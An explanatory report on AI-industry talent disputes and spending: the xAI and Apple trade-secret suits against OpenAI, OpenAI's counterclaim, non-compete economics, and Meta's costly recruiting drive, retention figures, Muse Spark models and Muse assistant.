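Pang's best-known work raises few legal problems. Zanzibar's design and AXLearn's code are public, and experience handling failures on large clusters is mostly general skill.

### When the hiring company is liable

A June 2026 ruling for OpenAI clarified what a company must prove against a rival that hired its staff. Elon Musk's xAI had accused OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed the suit in February. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time.

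xAI tried again with an amended complaint, and Lin dismissed that too on 15 June, this time without leave to amend. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to reveal secrets about the Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI had also relied on OpenAI's questions about his work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarizes her answer, which was that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft.

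A company isn't liable for the theft of files just because it hired the person who took them from a former employer. The former employer has to connect the new employer to the theft, for instance by showing that a manager asked for the files or that engineers used them knowing where they came from.

### Apple's claims against OpenAI

Apple sued both OpenAI's foundation and its company on 10 July 2026, less than four weeks after that ruling. It also sued Liu, OpenAI's hardware chief Tang Tan, and io Products, the device startup Tan co-founded and OpenAI bought. Apple brought trade secret claims against all five defendants and breach of contract claims against Liu and Tan.

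Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop and discovered in February, weeks after leaving, that a bug still gave him access to Apple's file storage. He wrote "LOL" to a former colleague. Apple says that while developing hardware for OpenAI, he downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a presentation on how Apple tests its main circuit boards. He allegedly also told the colleague, who was applying to OpenAI, which secret material to study for her interview.

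The allegations about Tan matter more for OpenAI's own liability, because he is one of its executives. According to Apple, he used Apple's internal code names to ask job candidates about unreleased products, and told some to bring "actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell". Apple also accuses OpenAI of pretending to have Apple's permission so that one of Apple's partners would perform a secret metal-finishing process.

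If Apple can prove this, it has the kind of connection xAI lacked. OpenAI replies that Apple is presenting ordinary job interviews as theft. Tan says he let candidates show only parts from products already on sale, and told them not to bring confidential material. That would be a strong defense for showing the parts, since anyone can buy an iPhone and open it, but it wouldn't explain questions about unreleased products.

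Apple counts "over four hundred" of its former employees at OpenAI, presumably including people who, like Pang, came by way of another company. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if the new hires took confidential documents and it was using them.

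Apple doesn't name Pang in its complaint or suggest that he did anything wrong. Sina Tech's detailed account of OpenAI's counterclaim doesn't mention him either. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the dispute is mainly about hardware, not the development of AI models.

Apple wrote that it raised its concerns with OpenAI in February and never got a reply. OpenAI says in *Apple is getting this wrong* that Apple has since admitted its outside lawyers emailed the wrong person after confusing two surnames. That makes OpenAI's silence look innocent, but it has no bearing on whether anyone took files.

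### OpenAI's counterclaim

On 27 November 2026 OpenAI filed an 81-page answer and counterclaim, joined by io, Liu and Tan. According to Sina Tech, it contains 12 claims, covering trade secrets, unfair competition and invasion of privacy. OpenAI mainly argues that Apple has created "a situation in which it can accuse virtually any departing employee" of theft (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*, 2026).

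OpenAI says Apple encourages staff to keep work files in their personal iCloud accounts and to discuss work over personal iMessage accounts, which copy everything to their other devices. Someone who resigns to join a competitor often has to leave the same day, with no time to separate the files. They can then appear to be stealing the files if they keep them, or destroying evidence if they delete them.

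This could weaken Apple's case, because a trade secret's owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells the court Apple’s trade-secret case is “a mess of Apple’s own making”* makes the same point about Apple's policies on devices and accounts. But mixed-up iCloud files can't explain why Liu opened files in Apple's own storage after he left, which he admits doing. He says that former colleagues kept asking him for help, and that his old manager even sent him a circuit diagram for an iPhone display. He denies using any of it for OpenAI.

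The court may therefore have to decide whether an engineer's former colleagues can give him permission to open Apple's files. Even if they can, their requests for help would allow him to open only the files he needed to respond, so it matters which files he downloaded and when.

OpenAI also accuses Apple of receiving stolen secrets. A man it calls Employee X left Apple, joined OpenAI in December 2025 and returned to Apple about six months later. OpenAI says he sent confidential files, including the measurements of unreleased devices, to his personal email and phone. He allegedly sent three compressed files on 28 May and six more on 1 June, the day before he left. OpenAI says that in July, at Apple's request, he briefed senior managers in Apple's Asia-Pacific operations on OpenAI's products.

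That last allegation matters most to Apple's liability. Without it, OpenAI would have little more than xAI had, which was a former employee who took files and a rival that hired him. Apple said in October that it had policies against using other companies' secrets and had found no evidence to support OpenAI's account.

OpenAI's other counterclaims concern competition more broadly. It says Apple pressured suppliers, one of which had to process OpenAI's parts on a separate night shift. It also says Apple's confidentiality terms are too broad, and objects to a clause that bars people from recruiting Apple staff for a year after leaving the company. California courts have struck down similar recruiting bans in recent years, so the objection to that clause may be one of OpenAI's stronger complaints.

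### Where the case stands

By late October, no trial had taken place and no court had decided whether anyone took a trade secret. On 14 October Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to order OpenAI's former Apple employees not to use Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). But he called Apple's request to inspect every device holding its secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that only a few people at OpenAI had done wrong, not 400.

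The two sides reached an agreement the next day, and Davila approved it on 16 October. The defendants promised not to use or disclose Apple's confidential information, to preserve evidence, and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that hold Apple information, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). The agreement meant Davila no longer had to rule on Apple's request for an injunction. OpenAI says it doesn't want Apple's secrets, so it gave up little by promising not to use them. The inspection is a bigger concession, because it could produce the evidence Apple needs.

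OpenAI had also asked Davila to dismiss the suit, partly because Apple hadn't identified a specific secret that OpenAI stole. Apple replied that it doesn't have to do so yet, citing Quintara, a 2025 appeals court decision, according to MacRumors (2026). California's trade secret law requires a company to identify its secrets before it can demand documents from the other side, which may be part of why Apple brought its trade secret claims only under the federal act. Defendants usually answer a complaint only after a request to dismiss it fails or is withdrawn, so OpenAI's November filing suggests the case is going ahead.

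### Free movement and investment

The best-supported argument for letting people change jobs freely is that it raises pay. Meta probably would not have offered Pang so much if Apple could have kept him out of the industry for a year. Evidence on more ordinary workers comes from Hawaii, which banned non-competes for technology employees in 2015. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that job changes then rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

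Some employers have shown that they expect competition for staff to be expensive. In the 2000s Apple, Google and several other companies secretly agreed not to approach one another's employees. The US Justice Department stopped this in 2010, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by workers who said the agreements had held down their pay.

Free movement also spreads knowledge. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because Massachusetts did enforce them. Lemley also partly credits California's rule for Silicon Valley's success. But the two regions differed in many other ways, so it is hard to say how much the rule mattered.

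Employers complain that they pay for knowledge and their rivals get it cheaply. If a company spends $50 million on experiments to improve its training methods, a competitor can get much of what an engineer learned from them just by hiring her. This may lead companies to run fewer experiments, and there is some evidence for this. The economist Jessica Jeffers found that when US states made non-competes easier to enforce, existing companies invested more, but fewer new ones started in industries that depend on specialized knowledge.

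AI companies in California have plenty of investment. Meta's capital spending more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but most of it paid for buildings and computers, which stay when people leave. It is harder to see how employees' freedom to leave affects research and training. A company that can't stop its engineers from leaving may also tell them less. Apple already restricts each project's files to the people working on it, which limits both what employees can take to a rival and what its engineers can learn from one another.

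## What Meta got for its spending

California law did not let Meta stop its recruits from joining rivals, so whether the hiring drive was worth the money depends on how many of them stayed and what they built at Meta. The products are easier to judge than retention, because Meta has released several models and a popular assistant since April 2026, while outsiders have no complete list of who still works there.

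### The eleven recruits in Zuckerberg's memo

The memo that Fortune printed is a good starting point for a count, because Zuckerberg named the eleven before anyone could know who would leave. A list drawn from later news coverage would contain too many leavers, since an exit makes news and another year in the same job doesn't. Seventeen months after the memo, only three of the eleven could be placed with any confidence:

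| Recruit | Came from | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | Announced his exit on 14 August 2026 |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | Still at Meta in May 2026 |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | Still at Meta when last reported |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | Expected to be a lead in TBD Lab in August 2025, then unclear |
| Jack Rae, Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Expected to be leads in TBD Lab in August 2025, then unclear |
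| Trapit Bansal, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Google, then the voice AI startup Sesame | Unclear |

Meta kept between two (18%) and ten (91%) of the eleven, depending on how many of the eight people whose status is unclear had left. The true figure is probably nearer the top, because journalists watched this group closely. Even Ethan Knight, who wasn't in the memo, made the news when he left after less than a month. But some departures may have gone unreported.

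Neither Pang nor Andrew Tulloch was on the list of eleven. 智东西 mentions the eleven and then says that Yu and Pang have both left, which makes it sound as if both had been on the list.

Matt Deitke is the best known of the recruits with very large pay packages who aren't known to have left Meta. He was 24 when Meta hired him in the summer of 2025. He had dropped out of a PhD at the University of Washington and worked at the Allen Institute for AI on Molmo, a chatbot that handles images and sound as well as text. He had also co-founded Vercept, a startup with about ten employees that was building AI agents. The New York Times reported that he turned down about $125 million from Meta, met Zuckerberg, and then accepted $250 million over four years.

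Deitke was working at Meta in August 2025 and isn't known to have left since. If he stayed for a full year and the reported terms are right, he may have received up to $100 million by August 2026. Meta doubled its offer after he said no, though his likely contribution hadn't changed, which suggests that it didn't base the price on a careful estimate of what his work was worth.

Pang, Deitke and Tulloch are the three recruits journalists most often link to nine- or ten-figure sums. Two of them left within a year, which is a poor result, but three people are too few to support a conclusion about the dozens of others Meta hired.

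### When Meta ended the arrangement

Meta ended some of the short stays itself. In late June 2026 it hired the team of Virtue AI, a safety startup that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. The team included co-founders Bo Li, Sanmi Koyejo and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and well-known AI safety researcher. Meta let the team go about three months later, as *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) first reported.

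A Meta spokesperson told Gold that "unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned". Andy Stone blamed a clash of working styles and said MSL was still working on safety, alignment and risk management, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026), a Korean report on the dismissals. This is only Meta's account, and "working styles" could mean anything from office hours to a dispute over whether a product was safe to release.

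This case matters when counting who stayed, because a retention rate normally counts dismissals and resignations alike, although they point to different mistakes. Higher pay or more interesting work may help a company that is losing people to better offers. But a company that dismisses a team after three months probably chose the wrong people or gave them the wrong job, and paying them more would only have made that mistake more expensive.

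### Retention rates at other companies

The most widely quoted comparison of AI companies comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. In its 2025 report on the tech job market, it looked at people hired at least two years earlier and calculated the share who were still at the company at the end of their second year:

| Company | Still there after two years |
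|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

Meta came last of these four, but the figure doesn't cover anyone recruited in the hiring drive. SignalFire published its report in May 2025, the month before Zuckerberg announced MSL, and everyone in the sample had joined by about the spring of 2023. Commentators have nonetheless used the figure as evidence that Meta can't keep AI researchers.

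Meta's figure also reflects layoffs. The company cut about 21,000 jobs in two rounds, announced in November 2022 and March 2023, and many of those laid off had joined during the pandemic hiring boom. Anthropic was growing fast in those years and had no comparable cuts. And Meta employs tens of thousands of people in sales, moderation and ordinary software development, whose reasons for leaving may have little to do with AI.

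Public profiles are an imperfect source, too. Some people take months to update theirs, and a few never do.

The rates still give a rough comparison for the eleven. If people leave at a steady pace, Meta's 64% retention after two years implies about 73% after seventeen months, or eight of the eleven. Anthropic's 80% implies about 85%, or between nine and ten. Meta's result could be anywhere from much worse than its old average to better than Anthropic's, depending on how many of the eight people whose status is unclear have stayed. Even a complete count would be weak evidence, because one more exit would change the rate by nine percentage points.

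Nobody can calculate a directly comparable figure yet, because the recruits of summer 2025 won't reach two years until summer 2027.

### What Meta did after Pang left

Meta did not announce any change to its researchers' contracts after February 2026. The large new pay plan it disclosed that year granted executives stock options tied to very high share prices. The plan may help Meta keep its executives, but it gave an engineer in Pang's position no new reason to stay.

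Meta's visible response to the exits was to hire more people. The Virtue AI team arrived in June, and Luke Metz came from OpenAI in August, ten days after Yu's announcement. Fried described Metz as the latest leading researcher to jump between several rival labs, which makes him a risky hire for a company trying to retain people. But Meta may have accepted that such researchers move often and decided that a year of Metz's time was worth having.

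Some working conditions at MSL may have made it harder to keep people. Wang had more than 200 direct reports, according to 投中网's *两次逆势下注，汪滔真能接扎克伯格的班？* (2026), a Chinese profile of him, and he admitted that he wasn't the best manager for so many people. Half an hour a week with each of them would take more than 100 hours, and a manager with so little time for each person is unlikely to notice that someone is unhappy before a rival does.

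投中网 also reports that, before the October 2025 job cuts, FAIR researchers needed approval to publish papers from TBD Lab, which held back valuable ones. That protects Meta's secrets, but researchers build their reputations by publishing, and some will leave if they can't.

Meta's rising share price was the strongest new incentive to stay. After Meta launched its Muse assistant in September 2026, its market value rose by about $234 billion in five trading days, according to 投中网. Meta has roughly 2.5 billion shares, so the gain was about $94 a share.

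The hypothetical researcher from earlier would still have had 187,500 unvested shares in September 2026. The rise would have added about $17.5 million to their value, more than a whole instalment was worth at the start. A rival would have had to pay that much more to replace the shares, even though Meta had granted no extra ones.

Pang had left about seven months earlier and would have missed the gain. Tulloch resigned the day after the launch, so he probably gave up unvested stock just before most of the rise. Someone who joined in the summer of 2026, when the shares were cheap, now has more to lose by leaving than most of the earlier recruits did. This incentive to stay will disappear if the share price falls again.

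### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after the memo in which Zuckerberg set the goal of reaching the frontier in a year or so. It is a reasoning model that can also interpret images, use software tools and coordinate several agents working on parts of one task. Meta had no reasoning model before, which was the most obvious gap in its range.

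Muse Spark scored 52 on an index that the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, according to 智东西. Muse Spark ranked between two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

The rise from 18 to 52 makes Meta's progress look larger than it was. Maverick was a year old and answered without reasoning first, and every leading company's models had improved greatly in that year. The comparison with Anthropic's models is more informative because they date from the same period as Muse Spark. By that measure, Meta had gone from well behind to slightly behind in nine months, which is impressive for a new team.

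Meta also said at the launch that its new methods could match Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computation. Some of that improvement would have come anyway. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of almost three per year. A tenfold improvement is much larger, but Meta was starting from a model that had disappointed people and could copy some of what its rivals had already worked out.

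Muse Image and Muse Video followed in July. On 10 August, Zuckerberg announced in an essay that Meta would release Muse Spark 1.2 as open source, together with a set of models called Muse Glimmer. He presented this as a challenge to Chinese companies and said their open models had an advantage because American labs face more restrictions on training data. Meta's shares rose almost 2% before the market opened, according to International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026).

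Anyone can download an open model and run it without paying Meta, so the company can't expect to recover its researchers' pay mainly by selling access to one. It has to earn the money through its own products, or by saving on work that outside developers do for free. This suits Meta, which gets nearly all its revenue from ads, but it makes the value of a better model hard to measure. Even if people spend more time on Instagram, it is difficult to say how much of that is due to Muse Spark.

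Meta released version 1.3 on 2 September, in its programming tool Muse Code and through a service for outside developers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports better results on coding and agentic tasks, and compares the model with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5. Meta held back the highest reasoning setting until it had finished more safety tests. Reviewers didn't consider 1.3 a top model, according to *OpenAI刹车，Meta狂飙，AI竞赛的“胜负手”变了*, a September article by the Chinese outlet 钛媒体. By then the year or so in Zuckerberg's memo had passed, and Meta was a serious competitor again but hadn't caught up.

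### The Muse assistant

Meta launched an assistant called Muse on 8 September 2026. A user gives it a goal, such as booking a hotel or canceling a subscription, and it searches the web, compares options, fills in forms and completes the order. It runs on Meta's servers, so it can keep working when the user's phone is off.

The early figures were very good:

| Measure | Muse | ChatGPT's app at the same stage |
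|---|---|---|
| Downloads in about 5 days (Sensor Tower) | 730,000 | |
| Downloads in the US and Canada in 12 days (Apptopia) | 2.8 million | |
| iPhone and iPad downloads in the same 12 days | 1.8 million | 1.3 million |
| Daily users on mobile devices in the US | 642,000 | 231,000 |
| US downloads in about 22 days (Sensor Tower) | 5 million | |

The last figure comes from 投中网 and the others from 钛媒体. All are outside firms' estimates, not counts by Meta.

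The comparison with ChatGPT is a little unfair to OpenAI. ChatGPT had been available on the web for about six months when its iPhone app came out in May 2023, so many of its users didn't need the app. Muse also arrived when people were used to AI, and Meta could promote it to the roughly 3.5 billion people who use its other apps every day. The daily figure is more encouraging for Meta than the downloads because it shows a good number of people came back. It is too early to tell whether they will still use Muse in a year.

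Meta's shares rose by 6.55% the day after the launch. Muse reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps after ten days, and the shares rose by 11.43% on the following Monday, 21 September. JPMorgan's analysts thought Muse had a better chance than any app since ChatGPT of becoming the most widely used consumer AI app.

The $234 billion gain went to Meta's shareholders, on paper, and they could lose it as quickly. Meta itself didn't receive the money, so the gain didn't cover the cost of its recruits, even though it was 23 times the $10 billion that 50 packages of $200 million each would have cost. Meta's shares fell by about 10% between the start of the year and 10 August, with investors worried about its capital spending. If the hiring drive caused the rise in September, it may also have caused some of that fall.

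Amazon blocked Muse from its website because Meta's software didn't identify itself and stored customers' login details. Muse is supposed to shop for people, so it is much less useful if large shops block it.

### Researchers or product managers?

Muse's success doesn't show that Meta was right to pay so much for researchers, because the model behind it wasn't the best available. 钛媒体 argues that Muse succeeded because it was easy to use, not because of its technology. In early 2026, most AI companies were concentrating on coding agents. According to 投中网, Wang told Zuckerberg that Meta's strength was in consumer products and that its AI should take over people's chores. Nat Friedman, the head of products, had been experimenting with the open-source agent OpenClaw, which he connected to his home cameras so it could check that he was drinking enough water.

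Those were product decisions, and Meta might have made them with a cheaper research team. It could even have built Muse on another company's model, as Apple did with Siri, though it would then have depended on a competitor.

But the assistant needed a model that was good enough. Wang kept a table of more than a hundred rows, each listing something Muse had to be able to do, a test for it and the score it had to reach. Meta wouldn't launch a model that passed 80 of the tests and failed 20. A version of Muse Spark 1.3 was the first to pass every test. Llama 4 would presumably have failed many of them, so the researchers' work was necessary even if it wasn't what attracted users.

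Vu Tran, who worked on Muse, gave a different reason for the launch date. He said the product was essentially finished in May and that Zuckerberg delayed it to improve its safety. Tran would have preferred to release it and fix problems later. In August a startup with 14 employees, Instinct, released a similar agent, and Zuckerberg called Wang and Friedman to a meeting and decided to launch. Both accounts could be true if the app was ready in May but the model wasn't reliable enough until September.

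Instinct's team of fourteen released a rival agent before Meta did, which suggests that good AI products don't require enormous pay packages. But the team didn't have billions of users to look after and could take risks that Meta couldn't.

### How much was Pang's work?

Pang left about seven weeks before Muse Spark came out, and his team had probably built some of the software that trained it. There isn't enough evidence to give him part of the credit for the model, or to conclude that Meta could manage without him because versions 1.2 and 1.3 followed on schedule.

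So many people contributed, including Ramani, Zhao and Yu, that Pang's share of the work is hard to isolate. Many of the engineers who kept Meta's clusters running had joined years before he did. No public document records who did what.

The amount of computation a model needs depends mainly on its design, training data and training method. Infrastructure software determines how quickly and cheaply the chips carry out that computation. Meta's claim about using a tenth of the computation therefore doesn't measure an infrastructure leader's work, because a team could make that cut and still waste half its chips' time.

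A useful test of Pang's contribution would compare how much of its chips' theoretical capacity Meta used on similar models before he arrived, while he was there and after he left, along with the hours lost to failures. Apple published such figures for AXLearn, but Meta hasn't for Muse. Even if Meta did, the figures would reflect a whole team's work, and some of Pang's decisions might have improved results only months after he left.

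For the same reasons, Muse Spark's shortcomings can't be blamed on Pang. It scored below Opus 4.6, but that could be because it learned from worse data, even if its cluster ran perfectly. And if Tran is right, Zuckerberg's caution, rather than a lack of computing power, delayed the assistant.

### Pay and capital spending

Meta's capital spending makes even the largest packages look small. It raised its forecast for 2026 to as much as $145 billion, which is almost $400 million a day:

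| Package | Reported total | Capital spending of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Pang | $200 million | 12 hours |
| Deitke | $250 million | 15 hours |
| Tulloch's refused offer, at its disputed maximum | $1.5 billion | Just under 4 days |
| Fifty packages like Pang's (hypothetical) | $10 billion | 25 days |

The packages would pay out over four years or more, so their yearly cost is smaller still. Spread over four years, Pang's is about 0.03% of a year's capital spending. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) mentions a plan to spend more than $600 billion in the US over three years. Fifty packages of $200 million would be less than 2% of that.

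This shows that Meta could afford the packages, but not that they were good value. Nearly any expense is small next to $145 billion, and a company that justified all its spending this way would waste a lot of money. If Meta's AI models fail, it can still use the data centers for its advertising systems.

Meta's median employee received $417,400 in 2024, so Pang's $200 million package would pay for about 480 people for a year. At the same rate, the 600 jobs that Meta cut from MSL in October 2025 would have cost about $250 million a year, the same as Deitke's package for all four years. Meta evidently believed that a few exceptional people were worth more than hundreds of good ones. That may be true for designing a model, where one good idea can improve everything, but is less obviously true for maintaining the systems the model runs on.

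### Can a short stay pay for itself?

Some defenders of these packages argue that a researcher who leaves after a few months can still be a bargain. The argument has some merit, because someone who leaves early gives up most of the money. In the earlier $200 million example, a researcher who left after seven months would keep between about $12 million and $69 million, depending on the terms.

Meta doesn't publish how much of its equipment it uses to train large models. Suppose it is $20 billion worth, and that the equipment lasts four years. Each year of use then costs $5 billion, and software that gets 1% more out of it is worth $50 million a year. The improvement needed to cover the researcher's pay is small:

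| Pay kept after seven months | Gain needed if it lasts one year | Gain needed if it lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| $11.7 million | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $34.2 million | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| $68.8 million | 1.4% | 0.5% |

An expert might well find another 1% in seven months, since well-built systems can differ by more than that. In Apple's tests, AXLearn and the chipmakers' own software differed by about 6% on Google's chips and 18% on Nvidia's.

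But the table overstates the expert's value, because Meta wouldn't have left the job empty. Suppose it could have given the job to an engineer on $3.2 million a year, the top of the range that 智东西 reported for Meta's AI engineers. If that engineer would have found 4% and the expert finds 5%, the expert adds only one percentage point, or $50 million a year. That still covers the extra cost of about $32 million. If the expert finds 4.5%, the extra half point is worth $25 million a year, and Meta loses money unless the gain lasts longer than a year.

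The effect on other people's pay could be much larger. Colleagues who learn that a newcomer is getting $200 million may ask for more or leave, and Meta can't easily say it lacks the money. Paying 1,000 of them an extra $500,000 a year would cost $500 million a year. To cover that, the expert's work would have to improve the use of the equipment by about 10% a year, instead of less than 1%. No figures show how far Meta's offers raised pay inside the company. OpenAI's special awards to about 1,000 employees in August 2025 suggest that such offers can be expensive for competitors too.

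A short stay is also worth less if the improvement doesn't last. Software for large clusters needs frequent changes as engineers install new chips and design new models, and people who understand why it works the way it does can make those changes faster. Losing Chintala, Pang and Ramani so close together would make it harder for Meta to keep the gains, even if all three left good systems and capable deputies behind.
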